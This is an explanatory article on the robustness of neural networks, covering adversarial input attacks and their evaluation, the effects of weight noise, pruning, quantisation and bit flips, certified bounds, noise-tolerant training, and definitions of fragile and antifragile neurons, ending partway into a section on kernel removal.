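# Non-fragile neural networks: sensitivity to weight changes, and filtering or pruning weights for robustness

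## Background: weights, adversarial inputs and how robustness is measured

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "frog", by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples with known answers. A trained network can still fail in two similar-looking ways. Small changes to its weights, from hardware faults, rounding or deliberate editing, can make its answers worse. An attacker can also make a change to the input that a person would hardly notice but that causes the network to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

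Researchers on non-fragile networks study which weights a network can lose without harm, and whether editing the weights after training can make the network harder to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022), Chandresh Pravin, Varun Ojha and colleagues sort the neurons of an image classifier by the effect of removing them, then alter the weights of the fragile neurons differently from the rest. Judging such edits takes care, because a defence that scores well against a weak attack can fail completely against a strong one.

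### Layers, weights and kernels

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more learned number (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons that work on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

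Many image classifiers use convolutional layers, in which the weights of one neuron form a small block, called a kernel, that covers one patch of the image at a time. A kernel 3 pixels high and 3 wide, applied to a colour image, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The network slides the kernel across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so these 27 weights produce a whole map of activations, called a channel. Deleting the kernel removes that channel from the input to later layers.

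Training uses a measure of error called the loss, a single number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the layers, and training repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, pixel by pixel. An attacker who has that gradient knows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

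Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which can affect the result of editing weights. During training, such a layer takes each channel's activations over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses averages of those statistics stored during training, which do not change when somebody edits the weights of the preceding layer. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2. The layer normalises an activation of 6 to (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If somebody halves the weights of the kernel, which has no bias, the activation falls to 3 and the normalised value becomes (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5. With recomputed statistics, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the result would still be 1. Some of the damage from changing weights may therefore come from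 outdated statistics, and a researcher who recomputes them can get a different result from one who does not.

### Adversarial inputs and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. For images, researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and let the attacker raise or lower each value by at most ε (epsilon), which is called the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 limit instead caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot. Most of the comparable results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes from airplane to truck, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size, while clean accuracy is its share on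 unchanged images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of the standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

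A linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias shows how FGSM works. It answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. On the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it answers "yes", which we assume is correct. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score by lowering the first and third inputs, whose weights are positive, and raising the second, whose weight is negative. With ε = 0.5, the input becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the score becomes 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which flips the answer to "no". The score fell by 1.75, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 0.5). No other change within the limit lowers the score further, so FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. Any ε above 1.5/3.5, about 0.43, would flip the answer in this example.

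Random changes of the same size are much less harmful. Of the eight ways to move three inputs up or down by 0.5, only the one above flips the answer. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the worst-case shift in the score is ε times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs, so many tiny changes add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If every weight of a linear classifier had size 0.016, an FGSM change of 8/255 would shift the score by about 1.5, while random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.03. In one of their experiments, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

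Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the mechanism that makes linear models vulnerable to adversarial inputs to explain their vulnerability too. The success of FGSM kept that explanation popular, though later evidence went against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version generally fall in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A robustness test that takes a single long step can therefore miss adversarial inputs well within the perturbation limit, because the step follows the slope at the starting point and the slope may change along the way.

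### Many small steps, and training against them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repairs this by taking many short steps and measuring the slope again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD does no better than FGSM on the three-weight classifier, because the slopes there always keep the same signs, but it is considerably stronger on a real network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network with the same weights and ε throughout, and reported accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

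That network was the product of adversarial training, which has been the standard defence ever since and is the natural comparison for any other. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current weights, and updates the weights on the attacked images. Each batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed since the last one.

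The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM inputs and cut its error on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%. But when Mądry and colleagues later tried FGSM training with a large ε, the networks learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of changes and had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on FGSM inputs at ε = 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of images under a strong attack.

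An FGSM score alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. It measures the share of images on which one particular step failed to cause a misclassification. Any attack gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where it failed, and FGSM's limit is often loose.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also make attacks fail without making the network any harder to fool. For example, multiplying the three-weight classifier's weights by 1,000 changes none of its answers, and the same input change of 0.5 still fools it. But the score on (1, 1, 1) is now 1,500. The usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, log(1 + e^(−score)) when yes is correct, is so flat at that point that its slopes are of the order of e^(−1500), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged and the classifier appears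 immune.

This is gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong only because it hides the gradient that a weak attack relies on. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the defences there that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained operations without a usable derivative. Others added randomness, so that any one gradient was a noisy sample, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers used smooth approximations to compute gradients for the first group, averaged the gradient over many random draws for the second, and rewrote the problem in other variables for the third. They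 broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Stochastic activation pruning, which drops activations at random, fell to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which showed no sign of masking, kept 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed checks that a reader can apply to a table of results. A one-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, and an attack without access to the gradient should not beat one that has it. Raising ε should raise the attack's success rate, and with no limit on ε every attack should reach 100%, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture. A gradient attack is broken if random guessing finds adversarial inputs where it finds none.

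### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Much of the trouble came from researchers choosing and tuning their own attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size whenever progress stalls. One maximizes the ordinary loss, and the other maximizes a loss made from ratios of differences between class scores, which multiplying the weights by 1,000 cannot flatten. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

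Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published deterministic networks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network scored 89.48% under PGD on the ordinary loss and 0% under PGD on the ratio loss. The choice of test can matter a lot even for adversarially trained networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In mid-2026 AutoAttack was still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable.

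Croce and Hein offered their fixed set of attacks as a minimum test. Such a set cannot anticipate every defence, so the final test is an adaptive attack, which researchers design for a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but these were often borrowed from earlier work and poorly matched to the new defence. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often gave lower robustness than adversarial training alone.

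One of the 13, the k-winners-take-all defence, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can therefore switch many activations on or off, which makes the gradient useless. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's test, robust accuracy was 39.99% under PGD on the ordinary loss and 20.44% under the Square Attack. The Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so its greater success is a symptom of masking. AutoAttack as a whole reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Further attacks reduced the same network's accuracy to 7.40%.

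### The current yardstick

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, lists both the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure, which may be lower if a better attack has been found. Its top CIFAR-10 entry at ε = 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues produced it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by adversarially training a large convolutional network on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Outside the ranking, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack in a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of the image to one another instead of sliding kernels over it.

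| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended convolutional network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 73.10% (75.28% under AutoAttack) |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% (AutoAttack only) |

MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network to suppress part of its internal signals. It seems to raise the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack by about one and a half points, but the modified network scores slightly below the original under an attack adapted to the operator.

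A robust accuracy of 100% is not a sensible target either. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much data and computation one adds. In a small experiment, they showed people images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because about a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

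An adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, and adversarial training usually lowers the network's clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended networks with undefended ones of the same architecture and still finds a substantial loss. One motive for filtering or pruning weights is to get robustness with less computation.

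Such methods need comparable tests, and the early ones did not get them. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* uses only FGSM, and its worked CIFAR-10 example sets ε = 0.01, about a third of 8/255. At that size, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 75.87% to 58.88%. That 58.88% is not comparable with the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, which was measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under that stronger test, the undefended network in the table fell to 0%, even though it started with much higher clean accuracy.

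## What happens to a trained network when its weights change

The experiments below use ordinary test images and change the weights, whereas the attacks described so far change only the input. Researchers study four kinds of weight perturbation. Random noise adds an independent random number to each weight. Removal sets some weights to zero. A worst-case shift moves every weight by at most a fixed amount, in whichever direction does the most harm. Rounding and hardware faults change a weight's stored value by keeping fewer digits or flipping a bit in memory.

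Weight changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. The three-weight classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), scores 1.5 on the input (1, 1, 1) and outputs "yes". Because all three inputs are positive, the worst shift lowers every weight by the same amount h, which lowers the score by 3h and flips the answer if h is above 0.5. If each weight instead moves up or down by h at random, only one of the eight combinations lowers the score by 3h. Three lower it by h, and the other four raise it. The average change is zero, and the typical change is about 1.7h. The gap between the worst change and the typical one grows with the number of inputs, as it does between FGSM and random pixel noise.

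The effect of removing a weight depends on which weight is removed. Without its first weight, the classifier scores −0.5 and gives the wrong answer. Without the second, its score rises to 2.5, and without the third, it falls to 1. The answer is still correct in both cases.

### Random noise and removed connections

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested noise and removal on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, in which each neuron receives every output of the layer before. They perturbed one layer of a trained copy at a time, without retraining, and repeated each test three to five times with new random choices. They measured how often the correct label for an ImageNet photograph, out of 1,000 possible labels, was among the network's five best guesses. The intact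 network scored 79.1%, and random guessing would score 0.5%.

Removing a random half of the weights in AlexNet's first convolutional layer cut its score to 26.9%. Removing half of the second layer's weights instead left the score at 60.7%, and doing so in the third, fourth or fifth layer left it at 70.8% or higher. AlexNet lost less than 30% of its performance when over 70% of the connections in a layer above the second were removed, but it fell almost to chance when the same share was removed from the first layer. Half of the first layer's roughly 35,000 weights is only 0.03% of the network's 61 million, so the number of weights removed is a poor guide to the damage.

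The effects of noise followed the same pattern. When Cheney and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a layer above the second, with the same spread as that layer's weights, the network lost less than 6% of its performance. VGG-16, a deeper network, behaved similarly, although one of its earliest layers was surprisingly tolerant of noise.

Removing whole neurons did more harm than removing the same share of scattered weights. AlexNet lost over 95% of its performance when half of the first layer's kernels were removed, compared with 66% when half of that layer's weights were removed at scattered positions. Cheney and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A kernel that has lost half its weights can still respond to roughly its old pattern, but a deleted kernel passes on nothing, and the first layer receives only raw pixels and has less redundant information to draw on. They did not test this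 explanation directly. They also considered whether errors in early layers do more damage because they pass through more layers afterwards, but that alone would make the third layer clearly more sensitive than the fifth, and the differences there were small.

Two of AlexNet's dense layers lost less than 5% of performance with 80% of their weights removed. Its designers had trained those layers with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, so the network had already adapted to similar damage.

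### Worst-case shifts

Averages over random choices say little about the worst choice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the sensitivity of a network by the largest rise in loss that a bounded change can cause:

Δmax = maximum over allowed a of [ L(w + a) − L(w) ]

Here w is the list of weights, L the loss and a the change, which must have size ε and may alter at most n weights. Trying every a is impossible, so they used the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights. For a small change, the loss rises by about a · g, the sum of each weight's change times its slope. If the limit applies to each weight separately, the change that makes this sum largest is

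a = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This is FGSM applied to weights instead of pixels. When only n weights may change, the method picks the n with the steepest slopes.

Sun and colleagues also proved why random trials miss this direction. Among changes of a fixed total length to k weights, a random change typically has about 1/√k of the first-order effect of the best one, or about 1/4,500 for 20 million weights. A random change is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the average effect is zero to first order. The remaining average effect comes from the curvature of the loss and shrinks with the square of ε.

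They then shifted all the weights of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet.

| Shift per weight | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, gradient signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Changes chosen by the gradient method did visible damage at a hundredth of the size that random changes needed. Shifting only 100 weights chosen this way by 1 each reduced accuracy to 0.1%, while the same shift to 100 random weights had no visible effect. In a German-to-English translation network, the gradient-based shift reduced the quality score from 35.33 to zero, while the random shift reduced it only to 35.25. A recurrent language model was less sensitive and hardly changed at a shift of 0.01, which had ruined the accuracy of ResNet-34.

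These figures may still understate the worst case, because the method takes only one step along the slope at the trained weights. Sun and colleagues guarantee that this step comes close to the true maximum for small shifts, in a neighbourhood where the loss is smooth and convex. For larger shifts, taking several steps and recalculating the slope at each one, as PGD does with inputs, could do more harm.

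Sun and colleagues compared parts of a network by letting the attack change only a few weights in one part at a time. The normalisation layers were the most sensitive, which fits with how they rescale whole channels. Convolutional layers were more sensitive than dense ones, and early layers of ResNet-34 were more sensitive than late ones, in line with the AlexNet results. The comparison depends on how the weight change is measured, though. Sun and colleagues gave every part the same absolute shift, while Cheney and colleagues scaled their noise to each layer. In AlexNet, the spread of the weights is 0.056 in the first convolutional layer and 0.0023 in the first dense layer, so a shift of 0.01 is less than a fifth of the spread in the convolutional layer but more than four times the spread in the dense one.

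### Rounding and flipped bits

Phones and other small devices often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, which is called quantisation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a common scheme in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. The step size for a layer is its largest absolute weight divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1, where Q is the number of bits, and the computer stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. For the three-weight classifier at 4 bits, the step is 2/7, or about 0.29. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, about 0.14, so the score changes by at most 0.43 and the answer stays "yes".

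A flipped bit can have a much larger effect. The classifier's first weight, 2, is stored as the integer 7, or 0111 in binary. Flipping the leading bit gives 1111, which the usual format for signed integers reads as −1. The weight drops from 2 to −0.29, which reverses the classifier's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit example, one flip turns 85 into −43. Bits can flip by accident, but attackers can also cause flips with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program repeatedly accesses certain rows of memory until electric charge leaks into neighbouring rows.

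Quantisation offers some protection against bit flips, because an ordinary 32-bit weight has exponent bits, and flipping one of those can multiply the weight by an enormous factor. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on networks with 32-bit weights that had success rates of nearly 99%. But they also cite an attack on quantised networks that needed to flip only one well-chosen bit on average. Some large language models stop producing sensible text after losing a single weight.

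### Guarantees for bounded changes

A failed attack doesn't prove that weight changes of a given size are harmless. A certified bound does. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, defined it for one input x with correct class c. They sought the largest ε such that

f_c(Ŵ) − maximum over j ≠ c of f_j(Ŵ) > 0

for every set of weights Ŵ in which no weight has moved by more than ε. Here f_j is the score of class j on the input x, so the inequality means that the correct class stays ahead. For the three-weight classifier the answer is exactly 0.5. For a deep network the exact value is too expensive to compute, and Weng and colleagues compute a smaller value that is certain to be safe.

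The method calculates the range of sums that each neuron in the changed layer can produce when the weights move by up to ε, then encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over that range. For example, if a sum can lie between −1 and 3, the ReLU's output is at least 0.75 times the sum and at most 0.75 times the sum plus 0.75. Straight lines are easy to carry through the next layer, so the method can continue layer by layer to find the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each rival. If the correct class's lowest score exceeds every rival's highest score, ε is safe. The method repeats this with larger and smaller values of ε to find the largest that passes.

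The certified bounds are conservative. On a ten-layer network for MNIST digits, the bound for the last layer was 0.0083, while an attack that altered that layer to make the network misread chosen images used changes of up to 0.073, about nine times as large. Three layers earlier, the bound was 0.000002 and the attack's changes reached 0.042, a ratio of about 20,000. Weng and colleagues take the drop in the bound as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but they also note that the straight-line approximation gets looser with each layer it crosses. The attack's changes shrank by less than half while the bound shrank some 4,000-fold, so looseness probably accounts for most of the drop.

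Even loose bounds were useful. When Weng and colleagues kept an eight-layer network's rounded weights within limits derived from the bounds, its test accuracy on photographed house numbers improved by around 10%. The limits were averages or percentiles over 100 training images, so the rounded network had no guarantee that covered every image.

Zhang and colleagues built an exact check for single flipped bits. It replaces a vulnerable weight with an interval covering every value a flip could produce, then computes the range of possible outputs for a stated set of inputs. If that range is too wide to show whether the network is safe, the check recasts the question as an optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. It proved most of the ordinary networks in their tests safe from such flips. Those networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons, far fewer than the networks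 attackers have broken with a single bit.

### What the margin depends on

Weng and colleagues' procedure gives a number for each input but little sense of why one network tolerates more than another. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a formula for that. The "adversarial robustness" of their title concerns attacks on weights, with the images left unchanged. They assume a feed-forward network whose activation function is never negative, never decreases and never changes faster than its input, which is true of ReLU. If every weight in one hidden layer moves by at most ε, the correct class's lead over a rival shrinks by at most

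ε × ‖z‖₁ × A × D

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the signals entering the changed layer. Each hidden layer after the changed one has a largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, and A is the product of these largest sums. D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights in the last layer.

Suppose the signals add up to 10, two hidden layers follow with largest sums of 5 each, and D is 4. The lead can shrink by at most 10 × 25 × 4 = 1,000 times ε, so a lead of 2 stays positive for any shift smaller than 0.002. One more hidden layer with a largest sum of 5 would lower that threshold to 0.0004. If the shift is in the last layer, the lead can shrink by at most 2ε times the sum of the signals entering it, because one class's score can fall while the other's rises. When several layers change at once, their contributions add up, with each layer's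 incoming signals computed using the weights that have already changed.

The second result is about generalisation, meaning how well performance on the training examples predicts performance on new ones. Let R be the chance that some allowed shift in one layer makes the network misclassify a new example. Let Rₙ be the share of the n training examples on which the correct class leads by no more than γ plus the largest loss of margin that a formula of this kind allows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

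R ≤ Rₙ + (1/γ)(C₁ + C₂) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

C₁ measures the networks' flexibility by how well they could fit random labels. C₂ is the extra term for tolerating weight shifts, and it grows with ε and with the product of the other layers' weight sizes. The result assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source and that the weight matrices stay within fixed size limits. It doesn't cover test images that come from a different source than the training images, including adversarial inputs.

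Both results favour small weight sums, so Tsai and colleagues added two penalties to the ordinary training loss, one for the worst loss of margin and one for the weight sums themselves. They attacked a four-layer MNIST network trained this way with a 200-step version of PGD that changes weights instead of pixels. The network's area under the curve of accuracy against shift size was about twice that of an ordinary network over the range of shifts they tried. Rounding the weights to 2 bits also reduced its accuracy by only a third as much. Training on attacked weights, the analogue of adversarial training on inputs, did not work well in their tests.

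### Training a network to tolerate changes

Training with attacked weights has worked on other networks. At each training step, Sun and colleagues used the gradient to compute a harmful shift in the weights, then minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the shifted weights. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 94.26% to 96.12% with no perturbation, and from 71.44% to 87.92% under a shift of total length 0.2.

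Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a closely related method that is now much better known. It takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. It aims to find a flat region, where the loss rises little when the weights move. Random weight perturbation (RWP) is simpler and adds fresh random noise to the weights before each gradient computation. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the two as ways to prepare networks for analog chips, whose physical imperfections act as noise on the weights.

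They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, on CIFAR-100 and tested it with Gaussian noise of strength σ, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. Without this scaling, a network could gain tolerance just by making all its weights larger. Each figure below is an average over ten draws of noise on each of three trained networks, at the best setting for that noise level.

| Test noise σ | Ordinary training | RWP | SAM | RWP, ramped | SAM, ramped |
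|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.65% | 79.12% | 78.26% | 79.49% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.26% | 76.82% | 77.00% | 77.13% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 71.04% | 66.51% | 72.43% | 68.11% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 61.36% | 53.61% | 65.27% | 60.24% |

SAM was better at small noise and RWP at large noise. SAM also gave the most accurate network without noise, at 81.15% against 79.31% for ordinary training. At σ = 0.07, results varied by two or three points between draws of noise, but the gap between the methods was larger.

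SAM had trouble at large noise because long steps ρ interfered with training. A step of 0.8 lowered accuracy to 72.34% without noise and 19.02% at σ = 0.07, although one would expect more test noise to call for a longer step. Jacobson and colleagues found that long steps drive the network early on into regions so flat that the gradient nearly vanishes, and training stalls before the loss is low. They therefore started the perturbation at zero and raised it gradually, which produced the results in the table's ramped columns. With this schedule, the best ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

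They also found that RWP worked best when the training noise was stronger than the test noise. For test noise of 0.07, training at 0.07 gave 59.39% and training at 0.08 gave 61.36%. That difference is within the variation between draws, but the best training noise exceeded the test noise at every level they tried. They explained this with a bound they derived on the loss under noise. Stronger training noise raises the training loss but reduces the bound's allowance for new data.

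Simulations of two kinds of memory chip gave similar results. On flash memory with small errors, ramped SAM reached 80.84% and ramped RWP 78.89%. On resistive memory, whose errors were about ten times as large, ramped RWP reached 74.33%, the best version of SAM 68.42%, and ordinary training 65.61%.

### Language models on noisy chips

Analog chips can run language models with less energy because they multiply inside the memory that holds the weights. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that simulated analog noise reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, by more than 40% on several tasks. Training small add-on matrices under noise raised its score on a reasoning test from 37.98% to 70.74%. The digital version also improved with training, so the gap between the analog and digital versions narrowed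 less, from nearly 30 points to about 15. *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) adapted two smaller language models to noisy chips and kept their performance close to that of digital versions with 4-bit weights.

The damage also depends on how a model produces its output. Most language models write from left to right, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong word can cause errors in everything after it. Diffusion language models start from a masked text and fill in the positions they are most confident about first. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types with the main matrix multiplications running on analog chips. At a noise level of 0.15, meaning random errors of about 15% of each weight, Llama-3-8B fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, fell from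 70.2% to 62.8%.

Those two models had different training data and prompts, but smaller models with matched training differed in the same direction. The diffusion model's many passes over the text do not seem to help by averaging out the noise, since drawing new noise for each pass gave no consistent advantage over keeping it fixed. The timing of word choices mattered more. When Feng and colleagues forced a small diffusion model to settle a word in the first round, 83.5% of what followed deviated from the reference, compared with 26.5% when they waited until round eight.

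## What makes a neuron fragile, non-fragile or antifragile

Some weights clearly matter much more than others, but to separate fragile neurons from those the network can spare, researchers must also decide what change to make to the network, how to measure the result, and what reference to compare it with. Engineers used the word "fragile" in a precise sense before anyone applied it to neurons, and they disagreed about the same decisions.

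### Fragile controllers and antifragile systems

A controller is a device or program that measures the state of a machine and corrects it, as a thermostat does with a heating system. Its formula contains coefficients, which play much the same role as a network's weights. Engineers could already design "robust" controllers, which still work when the designer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that such a controller can be extremely fragile, meaning that a tiny change in its own coefficients can make the whole system unstable. Abdallah, Jadbabaie and colleagues (1998), in *Robust, non-fragile and optimal controller design via linear matrix inequalities*, then designed a "non-fragile" controller, which tolerates specified errors in both the model of the machine and its own coefficients.

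Part of the fragility came from the way Keel and Bhattacharyya measured it. They divided the length of the smallest destabilising change in the coefficients by the length of the full list of coefficients, where length is the square root of the summed squares. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the case of a controller for an electromagnetic suspension. Its coefficients range in size from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, and a change of length 1,179 destabilises the system. Dividing by the total length gives a tolerance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent, but almost all of the change falls on the smallest coefficient, which it cuts by 80%. Moreira and Basilio instead calculated the percentage by which all the coefficients could change at once, and got 6.58%. The same calculation raised the tolerance of another of the original examples from 0.00002% to 0.04%, so that controller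 is fragile by either measure.

The idea of antifragility comes from work on financial and physical risk. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call a thing fragile if variability harms it and antifragile if it benefits from variability. Their measure of fragility concerns the bad outcomes. Let X be the outcome, Ω a central value and K a much worse level. Then

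s = average of (Ω − X), counting only outcomes below Ω

ξ = average of (Ω − X), counting only outcomes below K

where the other outcomes count as zero. Fragility is the rate at which ξ rises as s rises, or in other words how quickly severe harm grows when the downside becomes more variable. Something is robust if this rate stays under a stated limit at K and at every worse level. Antifragility takes two conditions, robustness against bad outcomes and good outcomes that grow with variability, so no single number can express it.

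Taleb and Douady also proved a link between fragility and the shape of a thing's response to stress. A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in one fall. If damage grows with the square of the knock, ten knocks of size 1 do 10 units of damage in total, while one knock of size 10 does 100. The curve of performance against stress is then concave, which means it starts nearly flat and falls more and more steeply. Stress that varies widely therefore does more harm than steady stress with the same average. Variability helps when the response is convex, which means it curves the other way.

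### Removing kernels one at a time

The first test for fragile neurons uses nothing more complicated than an average. In *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, which they first presented at a 2021 conference, Pravin, Ojha and their co-workers tested ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They worked only on the first convolutional layer, which has 64 kernels, and wanted to know whether attacks act mainly through the fragile ones. They removed one kernel, measured the network's accuracy on the test images, put the kernel back and removed the next. This gave one accuracy aᵢ for each kernel i. A kernel is fragile if

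aᵢ < (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₆₄) / 64

that is, if the network does worse without it than the average over all the single removals.

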